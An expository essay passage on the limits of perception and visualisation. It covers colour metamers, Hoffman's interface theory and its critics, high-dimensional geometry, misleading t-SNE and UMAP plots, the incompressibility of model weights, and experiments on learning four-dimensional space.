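short: A = 8 + 5 = 13, B = 12 + 1 = 13

medium: A = 2 + 10 + 8 + 3 = 23, B = 3 + 2 + 16 + 2 = 23

long: A = 5 + 8 + 9 + 3 = 25, B = 1 + 16 + 6 + 2 = 25

Light A has five times as much blue-green as light B and half as much green, but nobody with these cones could tell them apart. With five bands and three cone types, there are two independent ways to change a light's spectrum without changing its colour, and with 31 bands there are 28. Phone screens rely on this when they show a lemon using a mixture of red and green light whose spectrum is very different from the lemon's.

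Other animals lose different information. Bees also have three types of colour receptor, so their colour vision has as many dimensions as people's, but one type responds to ultraviolet, so they see different colours. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) points out that many flowers look totally different in ultraviolet, and suggests that bees with human eyes would struggle to find food. Many birds have four types of cone. An animal with an extra receptor for the blue-green band alone would get a reading of 5 from light A and 1 from light B, so it would see two colours where people see one. But more types of receptor don't guarantee finer vision. Some mantis shrimps have twelve, yet in tests they are worse than people at telling similar colours apart.

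The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. In his best-known example, a tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. It uses warmth to detect whether it has landed on an animal, and touch to find a bare patch of skin. Its *Umwelt* does not include the colours and sounds of the forest.

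### The claim that fitness beats truth

A tick's Umwelt is narrow, but the warmth it detects is real. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks human perception is less faithful to the world than that. *The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file may appear as a blue rectangle although nothing in the computer is blue or rectangular. The icon is useful because it hides the circuitry. *Objects of consciousness*, which Hoffman wrote with Chetan Prakash, applies the comparison to lions. On this view, something in the world triggers the experience of a lion but almost surely doesn't resemble one.

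In this debate, a perception is "veridical" if it preserves some structure that exists in the world. Loudness is the standard example. Within the range of human hearing, a sound wave with a greater amplitude sounds louder, so the order of the sensations matches the order of the amplitudes. Hoffman argues that natural selection favors perceptions that preserve the order of payoffs, which may differ from the order in the world.

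The two orders come apart when a middle amount of something is best. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, with these payoffs (Berke and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate a payoff function):

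0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

Suppose also that a frog can see a pool only as red or green. One kind of frog tracks salt, seeing levels 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green. The pools it sees as red are worth 11 on average and those it sees as green are worth 9.2, so it prefers red. Another kind tracks payoff, seeing levels 4 to 8 as green and all others as red. The pools it sees as green are worth 17.6 on average, and those it sees as red are worth 4.

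When each frog chooses between two pools with different, randomly chosen salt levels, the salt-tracker averages a payoff of 10.7, barely more than the 10.2 it would get by choosing at random. The payoff-tracker averages 13.9, even though it cannot tell the freshest pool from the saltiest because both look red to it. Moving the salt-tracker's colour boundary to between levels 3 and 4 raises its average to 12.0, the best it can do with two colours. If frogs leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, payoff-trackers that start as 1 frog in 100 will outnumber even these improved salt-trackers within 33 generations.

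This result, however, depends on the frogs having so few colours. A frog with eleven colours, one for each level, could always pick the better pool, and no frog that merged some levels could beat it. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives an example with four equally likely states. One perceiver separates the states into two pairs that suit a certain task, and solves it perfectly. Another distinguishes three groups, so it has more information on average, but it merges two states that the task requires it to separate and gets only 75% right. Dropping distinctions never improves the best score a perceiver can reach, unless keeping them takes resources. The payoff-tracking frog wins because it uses its two colours for the right distinction, so the contest does not show that perceiving the truth is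 a disadvantage in general.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, give the general argument. Two animals take turns to choose among territories, and each territory gives off a sensory signal. Both animals know how common each state of the world is, which signals it tends to produce, and how much it is worth to them. They differ in how they choose:

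- The "Truth" animal works out the single most probable state behind each signal and looks up what that state is worth.
- The "Fitness-only" animal averages the payoffs of all the states that might lie behind the signal, weighted by their probabilities.

The paper's example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The rich food turns up one time in seven, and the others three times in seven each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each food behind each of two signals:

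| | Rich food (20) | Middling food (4) | Poor food (3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Signal 2 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The Truth animal interprets signal 1 as the middling food and signal 2 as the poor one, so it chooses signal 1 and averages 5. The Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 and averages 6.6.

By definition, no choice of signal has a higher expected payoff than the one Fitness-only prefers. Truth can at best prefer the same one. Prakash and colleagues therefore ask how often the two will agree, and conclude that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only eventually takes over a very large population is at least

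(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of different signals. With four signals this is one third, with eleven it is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%.

But "Truth" is an odd name for a strategy that loses because it ignores a truth about the world, the one-in-five chance that signal 2 means the rich food. The winner uses more accurate information, including a list of the possible states and their probabilities. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) raises the question of whether fitness itself needs truth in such models. Prakash and colleagues say that they gave both animals the same framework so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that they think it is misguided to treat perception as inference about an objective world. The theorem is then an argument against a rival theory of perception, and a much weaker argument that evolved animals lack accurate models.

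### Which payoffs, and how many tasks

Hoffman's argument also depends heavily on the phrase "all possible payoff functions". In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) prove that the share of payoff functions that preserve structures such as order shrinks towards zero as the numbers of world states and payoff values grow. For example, with ten amounts of a resource and ten possible payoffs, there are ten billion payoff functions, and only 92,378 of them never fall as the amount rises. But nearly all the others vary erratically, so that 6 grams of salt might be ideal, 7 deadly and 8 ideal again. Berke and colleagues observe that an animal would gain nothing by perceiving a quantity whose payoffs varied like that. Counting every function equally therefore tells us little about the payoffs animals face. Humped payoffs are a better argument for Hoffman because they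 are smooth, and they are common because bodies need to keep water and salt within limits.

*Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, by Hoffman, Singh and Mark, describes the simulations that provided the early evidence for Hoffman's view. Some used genetic algorithms, in which a program generates random perceivers, lets those with higher payoffs leave more copies, and adds random mutations. Perceivers that preserved the order of amounts could go extinct. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues looked for the code needed to rerun selected early simulations exactly but did not find a complete package.

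Berke and colleagues built their own version, with eleven amounts, two colours and 1,000 creatures evolving for 1,500 generations. They confirmed the original result for creatures with one task, as order-preserving perception came to dominate in only 8% of runs. Then they gave the creatures more tasks, each with its own payoff function, but required them to see a given amount as the same colour in every task. The frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs may also need fresh water to find larvae to eat, and eyes tuned to the first task are poorly suited to the second. Order-preserving perception came to dominate in 12% of runs with five tasks, a majority with 200, and 97% with 2,000. It also came to dominate with only two tasks when they differed enough.

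Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, got a similar result with only two situations. His model is based on bark beetles, which judge a tree by its smell and bark colour. When a middle strength of smell was always best, the best payoff-tracking perceiver averaged 0.67 and the best order-preserving one 0.48. When he made a weak smell best on dark trees and a strong smell best on light ones, order-preserving perception averaged 0.66 and the best alternative 0.44, because a beetle that knows how strong the smell is can combine that with the bark colour.

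Hoffman and Singh (2012) saw no principled reason why having more goals should make a creature's perception truer, but left the question open until somebody modelled it. Later models support Hoffman's critics, at least for creatures whose perception stays the same when their goals change. Berke and colleagues think human perception is like this, because the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, though they acknowledge that psychologists dispute the general claim. The most successful perceivers in Berke and colleagues' models also know very little, since one that sees two colours and preserves order can only tell "low" from "high".

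Angelucci et al. argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that partly accurate perceivers do better once the model includes a changing environment. Prakash and colleagues answer that both animals in their model face the same payoffs at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. This reply holds only if the animals learn the new payoffs at once, because the theorem assumes that they know them.

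Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* offers a compromise, supported by proofs. When one way of perceiving must serve many tasks, the best one keeps exactly the distinctions that at least one task requires, as far as the animal's capacity allows, and can drop the rest without doing worse at any task. Metamers fit this account well. People can't tell lights A and B apart, presumably because the difference seldom mattered to their ancestors, but the distinctions they do perceive can still be real.

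### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Hoffman cites an Australian jewel beetle, whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, as evidence that the beetle relies on tricks that worked in its old surroundings and not on true information. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that the case against veridical (accurate) perception rests on early misapprehensions. Martínez reports Cohen's view that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface, in which case its behaviour is mistaken but its perception is accurate. Hoffman replies, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perceptual experiences are just solutions good enough to outcompete rivals, and that they represent neither payoffs nor objective features of the world.

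That answer raises a more serious objection. Biologists learned about beetles, bottles and natural selection through observation. If perception reveals nothing about the objective world, that evidence for evolution seems to be undermined, along with the argument that depends on it. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, calls the argument self-defeating for this kind of reason. Hoffman's defence appeals to Universal Darwinism, the idea that variation, inheritance and selection work on anything that copies itself, whatever it is made of. The mathematics of evolution would then hold even if beetles were only icons. Bagwell thinks this defence leads to a fatal dilemma. One difficulty is that the mathematics alone does not establish that human perception evolved under payoffs of the relevant kind. Hoffman needs evidence from biology to establish that, and biologists gather that evidence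 through perception.

Hoffman's argument can also be read more modestly. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) states in its abstract that if perception involves inference about the objective world, then a strategy that seeks only the highest expected payoff does better than one that tries to estimate the true state. Hoffman can therefore assume his opponents' picture for the sake of argument and try to show that it refutes itself. This avoids the charge that his own argument is self-defeating, but it gives no positive reason to believe that the world lacks space, time or lions.

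### How instruments recover what the senses discard

A spectrometer measures separately the wavelengths that a cone adds together. Light falls on a grating, a surface with fine parallel lines, which sends each wavelength off at its own angle. If the lines are a distance *d* apart, the wavelength λ leaves at an angle θ given by

*d* sin θ = λ

With 500 lines to the millimetre, *d* is 2,000 nanometres, so light of 500 nanometres leaves at 14.5 degrees and light of 600 nanometres at 17.5. A row of detectors measures the power at each angle, and a screen shows the readings as a graph. Lights A and B look identical, but their graphs have clearly different shapes. The viewer's three types of cone still lose the difference in wavelength, but the instrument has turned it into a difference in position, which people see very well.

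Colour differences that people can barely see can matter a great deal. In 1868 astronomers studying the Sun's light found a yellow line at about 587.5 nanometres. Its colour is almost indistinguishable to the eye from that of the pair of lines sodium produces at 589.0 and 589.6, but no known element produced a line at that exact wavelength. The astronomer Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new element, helium, which chemists isolated on Earth in 1895.

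An animal's Umwelt affects what it thinks to look for, but people sometimes discover by accident things they cannot sense. In 1800 William Herschel was measuring how much the different colours of sunlight heat a thermometer. He discovered infrared when a thermometer he had placed just past the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, warmed up more than the others.

Hoffman could say that a graph is one more icon. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which he co-wrote, argues that observers make physical measurements with their own perceptual and conceptual systems. Even if that is right, the spectrometer gave astronomers a distinction that their eyes had discarded, and they used it to find an unknown element. A limit on the senses is therefore a limit on what people can know without instruments. The instrument does much less to help people take in and combine all 31 numbers, which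 they must still do to use them.

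## What mathematics says about spaces with many dimensions

A spectrum of 31 numbers is a point in a space of 31 dimensions. Nobody has seen such a space, so people tend to rely on intuitions from three dimensions, which can be wrong by enormous factors. This makes it hard to picture what an AI system does with lists of thousands of numbers. Mathematicians can still prove theorems about these spaces, including some that explain why pictures of them fail.

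### Where intuition from three dimensions fails

Put a ball in the smallest cube that will hold it. In three dimensions the ball fills 52% of the cube. Hayes (2011), in *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension*, a magazine column, works out what happens in *n* dimensions. A ball of radius 1 has volume

V(n) = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(m + 1) is just m! when m is a whole number. The cube has sides of length 2, so its volume is 2ⁿ. In ten dimensions the ball's volume is π⁵/120 = 2.55 and the cube's is 1,024, so the ball fills 0.25% of it. The ball still touches every face of the cube, and a slightly larger one would not fit.

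Probability helps explain this. Each coordinate of a random point in the cube lies between −1 and 1, and its square averages ⅓. The point is inside the ball only if its squared coordinates add up to 1 or less. In three dimensions the sum averages 1, and about half the points are inside. In ten dimensions it averages 3.3. In a hundred it averages 33.3 and varies little from point to point, so almost no points are inside. A hundred dice almost never add up to anything near 100 for the same reason. Bar and Pozdnyakov (2024), in *High Dimensional Space Oddity*, credit a 1996 paper by Talagrand with highlighting this connection between the law of large numbers and geometry, and they use it to solve a geometric problem that looks intractable.

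In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for every dimension. A three-dimensional ball such as an orange therefore has about 3% of its volume in the outermost 1% of its radius, while a ball in 1,000 dimensions has 99.996% of its volume there. The general bound, given in the lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data*, is that in *d* dimensions at least 1 − e^(−εd) of the volume lies in the outermost fraction ε of the radius.

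Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are typically almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If each direction is written as a list of *d* numbers whose squares add up to 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching places. In a random direction each number is roughly 1/√d in size, so each product is roughly 1/d in size and may be positive or negative. The positive and negative products mostly cancel, so all *d* of them add up to about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees.

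| Dimensions | Share of the cube that the ball fills | Share of the ball in its outermost 1% | Typical cosine (plus or minus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 3% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 63% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁸⁷ | 99.996% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸⁵¹ | all but 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.01 |

A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for more than 70 billion directions if every pair may be up to six degrees off perpendicular. This is how a model can represent far more features than its vectors have numbers.

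### What a plot has to lose

On a sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. In three dimensions, a fourth point can be added off the page to form a pyramid with four triangular faces, but a fifth cannot. Li and Mossel (2026) recall in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that a space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* + 1 points that are all the same distance apart.

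But it is easy to write down a thousand points that are all the same distance apart. If a thousand people each speak one language, and no two speak the same one, we can record each person as a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the language they speak and a 0 for each of the others. Any two lists differ by 1 in exactly two places, so every distance is √2.

These people are all equally different from one another, but any three-dimensional plot must show some pairs at least nine times as far apart as others. If we draw a ball around each plotted point, with a diameter equal to the smallest gap between any two points, the balls don't overlap, so together they have the volume of one ball ten times as wide. No shape has more volume than a ball of the same width, so the whole collection is at least ten small balls across, and the two most distant points are at least nine of those gaps apart. On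 a flat page the factor is at least 30.

A plot that does not preserve distances could still show which points are neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) shows that even this usually takes more dimensions than a plot has. Suppose a film resembles twenty others that do not resemble one another. A faithful plot has to place all twenty close to the film but farther from each other, and a point has room for only five such neighbours on a page and twelve in three-dimensional space. For the overwhelming majority of possible patterns of neighbours among *n* points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, even if the plot may blur the line between neighbours and non-neighbours somewhat. The paper also cites a stronger result from 1989 for ordinary distances with no blurring, which shows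 that nearly all patterns among 1,000 points need at least 67 dimensions.

Most of those patterns are random, and people don't usually set out to plot random patterns. But the required dimension still grows when each point has just a few neighbours, and only slightly more slowly. It also typically grows when the points form clear clusters, which is the kind of structure people hope to see.

Distances survive much better in a few thousand dimensions than in three. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the basic result, now called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, in 1984. In one standard version, for any *n* points and any permitted error ε between 0 and 1, there is a map into *k* dimensions that multiplies every squared distance by something between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

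k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million points with 100,000 coordinates each and an ε of 0.2, ln *n* is 13.8 and the formula gives 55.26 / 0.01733, or 3,189 dimensions. No distance between two points changes by more than 11%. The formula does not depend on the original number of coordinates, so 3,189 dimensions would also be enough if each point had a billion.

The map simply computes each new coordinate as a sum of all the old ones with random weights. After suitable scaling, the squared difference between two points on one new coordinate is a very noisy estimate of their true squared distance. Averaging 3,189 of these estimates removes most of the noise, leaving a typical error of only 2.5% for a pair. The formula requires so many dimensions because its guarantee has to hold for all 500 billion pairs at once.

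Reducing data from 100,000 dimensions to 3,189 greatly helps a computer search for similar items. It doesn't help a person who wants to look at the points, and the formula gives no guarantee for a reduction to three dimensions (*k* = 3).

### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots can mislead

Researchers who want to look anyway often use t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, or a later method called UMAP. For each point, t-SNE computes

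exp(−d² / 2σ²)

for every other point, where *d* is the distance between the two and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. It divides each result by the total, so every other point gets a share of similarity and near ones get most of it. Then it places dots on a page and moves them about until similarities computed from the page match these as closely as it can make them.

Because only shares matter, adding the same amount *C* to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels in the division. Suppose members of the same group are 1 apart and members of different groups are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to √1001 ≈ 31.64 and √1009 ≈ 31.76. Members of different groups are now only 0.4% farther apart than members of the same group, instead of three times as far apart, but t-SNE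 can draw exactly the same picture.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data with hardly any clustering. For genetic data on 2,638 cells, they built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and a nearly indistinguishable plot. They also altered the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% or less, and t-SNE produced strikingly different plots depending on the alterations. Finally, they proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, so a real outlier may appear in the middle of a cluster.

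Ignoring a constant can also be useful, because independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that discards that amount may find groups that the noise had hidden. The impostor dataset also keeps each cell's neighbours in the same order as the original. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that researchers generally regard t-SNE and UMAP as the most successful methods for plotting clustered data, because they tend to separate existing clusters well. Bergam and colleagues review proofs that t-SNE does this when the clusters are far enough apart. These plots therefore show strong clusters more reliably than they show how strong a visible cluster is.

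Li and Mossel prove that the best plot of a set of equidistant points, by t-SNE's own measure of success, puts them all on the same spot. In practice, the program usually stops at a plot that small changes cannot improve, which may be more informative than the best one. Chance also affects UMAP's results. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP runs on the same data with the same default settings. Points from one class appear among those of another in only one of the two plots.

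Research on language models often uses these plots, so they can mislead people about AI representations as easily as about cells. However, anyone who doubts a cluster can use the original vectors to compute whether points are closer to their own group than to the next one. That calculation distinguishes the impostor cells from the real ones without requiring anyone to picture 50 dimensions.

### How mathematicians think about what they cannot picture

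Hayes describes a puzzle about a box with sides of length 4. In two dimensions, the box is a square that holds four discs of radius 1, one in each corner, with a gap in the middle for a smaller disc. In *n* dimensions there are 2ⁿ corner balls. The centre of each is 1 unit from the middle of the box along every axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is √n away, and the ball in the gap has radius √n − 1. This radius is about 0.41 in two dimensions. In nine it is 2, so the ball touches the walls of the box, and in ten the ball sticks out through them. It is very hard to picture a ball that sits in a gap between other balls and also pokes out of the box around them, but the proof takes one line and a schoolchild can check it.

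As with the tesseract, nobody needs a picture to follow the reasoning. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) made much the same point when asked how to imagine the extra dimensions of string theory. A video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown (transcript from Nagwa) compares this kind of reasoning to flying through cloud by instruments.

Besides proving statements, mathematicians have to guess which ones are worth trying to prove. Several accounts say the pictures they use for this have very few dimensions. A book passage in *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?* says the mental pictures are two- or at most three-dimensional, which is usually enough, and calls this the "dirty little secret of advanced geometry". In an online discussion, close04 recalls that mathematicians they met during a PhD pictured the equations rather than the spheres. Another commenter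 passes on advice attributed to Hinton, that to deal with fourteen dimensions one should picture three and say "fourteen" loudly.

*Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking* (임은천, 2015) reposts a forum answer in which the mathematician Terence Tao gives a more helpful account. He thinks of a high-dimensional space as the set of states of something familiar. For example, a one-megapixel image is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and changing the image moves the point. An ecosystem or a voting population can serve the same purpose. He also uses the law of large numbers to make sense of how nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. According to Tao, combining such intuitions with spatial ones takes both theory and practice, but people can eventually do it.

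*understanding math*, an account of what advanced mathematics is like from the inside, asks whether a certain kind of rotation of a five-dimensional object has a fixed point. It uses the question to illustrate how an experienced mathematician's intuition avoids aimless puzzlement. Any rotation about a centre can be split into turns within separate planes, each of which uses up two dimensions. Five is odd, so at least one direction is left over and does not move. A spinning top has an axis for the same reason, while a four-dimensional object can turn in two planes at once and keep only its centre still. Someone who has practised splitting rotations this way can answer the question for 5 dimensions or for 5,001 while picturing only turns in a flat plane.

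*As Thurston Says* criticises writers who draw general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Mathematicians may also be wrong about how they think, so their accounts are better evidence that some people reason successfully without picturing than of how they do it. The title refers to the geometer William Thurston, whose essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) describes mathematicians as people who advance human understanding of mathematics and incorporate the new understanding into their thinking. If he is right, people build some of their intuition about high dimensions. Hayes reached the limits of his own intuition when he noticed that a ball of radius 1 has its greatest volume in five dimensions. He could see why from the formula, by comparing powers of π with factorials, but he had no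 geometric intuition for it.

### Many coordinates, few directions

Data with many coordinates often vary in only a few ways. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent quantities needed to locate each point within it. If a camera with a million pixels photographs a one-handed clock at random times, each photograph is a point in a million-dimensional space. But the angle of the hand determines the whole picture, so the photographs all lie on one closed curve and the intrinsic dimension is 1.

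A standard tool for finding such structure is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Take people's height and arm span, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose the correlation between them is 0.9. The first direction is then "taller with longer arms", and the second is "longer arms for one's height". Their variances are

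first: 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

second: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

so one number per person accounts for 95% of the variation. With fifty body measurements, each correlated at 0.9 with all the others, the first direction has a variance of 1 + 49 × 0.9 = 45.1 out of 50. A list of fifty numbers is then mostly one number, which people call size.

The clock photographs lie on a curve, so PCA, which measures only along straight lines, would need several directions to describe them. PCA can also fail completely, as it does for the thousand people with a language each, where it finds 999 directions with the same variance and there is no reason to keep one and drop another. Step 2 of the argument about AI requires a particular problem to need more dimensions than people can hold in mind, so counting coordinates does not settle whether that step holds.

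A summary can keep most of the variation in the data and still leave out what someone needs. The one-number summary of height and arm length keeps 95% of the variation, but a doctor looking for Marfan syndrome needs the other 5%, because people with this disorder of connective tissue often have long arms for their height.

### Models that have no short description

Most long strings of 0s and 1s have no description much shorter than themselves. The proof is a matter of counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. A description is also a string of bits, once somebody has fixed a language for descriptions. The number of strings at least 10 bits shorter than *n* is

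1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1

and each can describe only one thing. So fewer than 1 string in 512 has a description that saves even 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 has one that saves 20. A cleverer language does not help, because it can only change which strings are the lucky ones.

The weights of an AI model are a long string of bits, so the argument makes it conceivable that some models have no short exact explanation. It does not show that any particular model lacks one, because the count treats all strings alike, whereas training adjusts weights to fit regularities in data. No one is likely to prove that a large model has no short exact explanation, either. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a consistent system of axioms can prove that a string's shortest description exceeds a given length only up to some fixed limit. For the usual axioms of mathematics, that limit is tiny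 compared with the size of a model with billions of weights.

A description can also be short without being easy to understand. A short program can print the first million digits of π, but reading it does not tell anyone the 700,000th digit. Engineers often round a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of performance. This shrinks a model with 100 billion weights from 200 gigabytes to 50, but makes it no easier to understand.

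The counting argument also concerns exact descriptions, which people seldom need. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no short exact description. Someone who knows only that the coin was fair can still predict that heads came up between 499,000 and 501,000 times, and be right for about 95 records in 100, but they cannot predict toss 700,000 better than chance. A short account of an AI model may be useful and limited in the same way. "It goes mostly by floor area and distance from the station" could be a good approximation to a model that prices houses, and enough for a buyer comparing districts. It would not explain why the model valued one house at twice the price of the identical house next door.

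## Experiments on perceiving four-dimensional space

Mathematicians can prove theorems about spaces they cannot picture, but this doesn't settle whether someone could learn to picture one. Writers asked this about a fourth spatial dimension in the nineteenth century, long before anyone had the equipment to test it.

The narrator of Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) is a Square who lives in a plane. A Sphere visits him by passing through the plane, and he sees only a circle that appears from nowhere, grows, shrinks and vanishes. He believes in a third dimension only when the Sphere lifts him out of the plane and he looks down into his own house. He then asks to see a fourth, and the Sphere indignantly tells him it is inconceivable.

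The mathematician Charles Howard Hinton, who coined the word "tesseract", thought people could train themselves to do better than the Sphere. His exercises used small coloured cubes. A tesseract cut into three along each of its four directions has 81 pieces, and someone in ordinary space can see them as three blocks of 27 cubes, one block after another. Hinton wanted readers to memorise the blocks and then learn how turning the tesseract would rearrange the cubes. He believed this would eventually give them a real intuition of four-dimensional space, but he had little evidence beyond his own experience.

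In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré suggested that a person who devoted their life to it might perhaps learn to picture the fourth dimension. He thought people learn about depth by connecting the changing flat images in their eyes with the sensations of moving. A series of views of a four-dimensional object, changing by the right rules as the viewer moved, might teach them a fourth dimension in the same way. Experimenters have since tried roughly this, using computers to generate the views.

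Some of their displays show slices. A slice is the part of an object at one position along the fourth direction, just as the circle was a slice of the Sphere. Other displays show a projection, which is a kind of shadow of the whole object. In perspective, a point with coordinates (x, y, z, w) appears at

(x/w, y/w, z/w)

where *w* is its distance from the viewer along the fourth direction. Suppose the nearest cube of a tesseract is at distance 2 and the farthest at distance 4. The far cube then appears half as wide as the near one, which is why drawings of a tesseract often show a small cube inside a large one, with their corners joined.

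### A maze with a fourth direction

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano gave five adults a maze program to play on their own computers. They typically played 15 minutes to an hour a day for several weeks. The screen showed the view along a corridor with four straight stretches, each three to six cells long, and three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", which were arbitrary labels for the two directions along a fourth spatial axis. As a hint, the program made things redder the farther they lay in the hot direction and bluer the farther they lay in the cold direction.

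A beginner who came to a hot bend saw what looked like a dead end. Players could only turn and move forwards or backwards, so to go on they had to rotate until the hidden corridor was straight ahead. That turn also moved the corridor behind them to their hot side. Any direction in this maze could turn into any other, unlike in an office building, where people can keep track of height separately because up stays up whichever way they face.

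When players reached the end, they had to turn until the crosshairs pointed at the start of the maze, which was out of sight. The program then gave them the angle between their aim and the true direction. Someone pointing at random would be off by 90 degrees on average.

Subject 1 began at chance, with an average error of 97.2 degrees over the first ten mazes. The error fell quickly during the first 20, then stayed at about 46.3 degrees until roughly the 140th maze. It then fell again, averaging 15.7 degrees over the last ten of 194 mazes.

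An error of 46.3 degrees is much better than chance, but a player could do that well without grasping the fourth dimension at all. Suppose the four corridors are 4, 5, 3 and 6 cells long. They are all at right angles to one another, so the start of the maze is √(4² + 5² + 3² + 6²) = √86 cells away. A player who forgets the first corridor and points perfectly at the start of the second is working with only three directions and three lengths. The cosine of that player's error is

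√(5² + 3² + 6²) / √86 = √70 / √86 = 0.90

which makes the error about 26 degrees.

Aflalo and Graziano simulated two players who left out the first corridor like this. One had an average pointing error of 17 degrees in three dimensions, matching subject 1's error in ordinary three-dimensional mazes, and averaged 38 degrees in the four-dimensional mazes. The other pointed perfectly in three dimensions and averaged 28 degrees in the four-dimensional mazes, so even flawless three-dimensional reasoning of this kind cannot beat 28 degrees. Subject 1's error was higher than both simulated players' during the long plateau, but lower than both by the end.

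| Subject | 4D mazes played | Total minutes | Error, first ten | Error, last ten | Error in 3D mazes, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

By the end, subjects 2, 3 and 4 were also well below 28 degrees, and subjects 1 and 3 pointed slightly more accurately in four dimensions than in three. Subject 5 stopped at 28.1 degrees, almost exactly the score of the perfect three-dimensional player. Aflalo and Graziano could not tell whether subject 5 needed more practice or would never have succeeded.

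They describe 28 degrees as the lowest average error anyone could achieve with three-dimensional ability alone, but that holds only for a player who always leaves out the *first* corridor. A player who could leave out the shortest one would be wrong by 19 degrees in the example above, and by roughly 20 on average. Subject 3's error is still far below that average. Subjects 1, 2 and 4 beat it by only a few degrees over ten mazes, so their results are less certain than they appear.

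Earlier experiments also suggest that finding one's way is easier than grasping the geometry. Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, a web page about work by Greg Seyranian and others, describes a four-dimensional building with 18 rooms, in which players had to find a yellow box and hurry home. They quickly got faster, but they could do this by remembering landmarks and which room led to which. In a second set of experiments, players had to give the direction and distance of the first room. All of them improved, but only two showed that they could account for every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

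### Distance, angle and hypervolume

*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews several experiments that tested people's judgements of four-dimensional objects. In one, Ambinder and colleagues (2009) showed four adults a five-cornered shape, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. The participants saw it slice by slice, as if walking through it along the fourth axis, and estimated either the distance between two corners or an angle, without being told whether they were right. The true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their estimates, depending on the person and the task.

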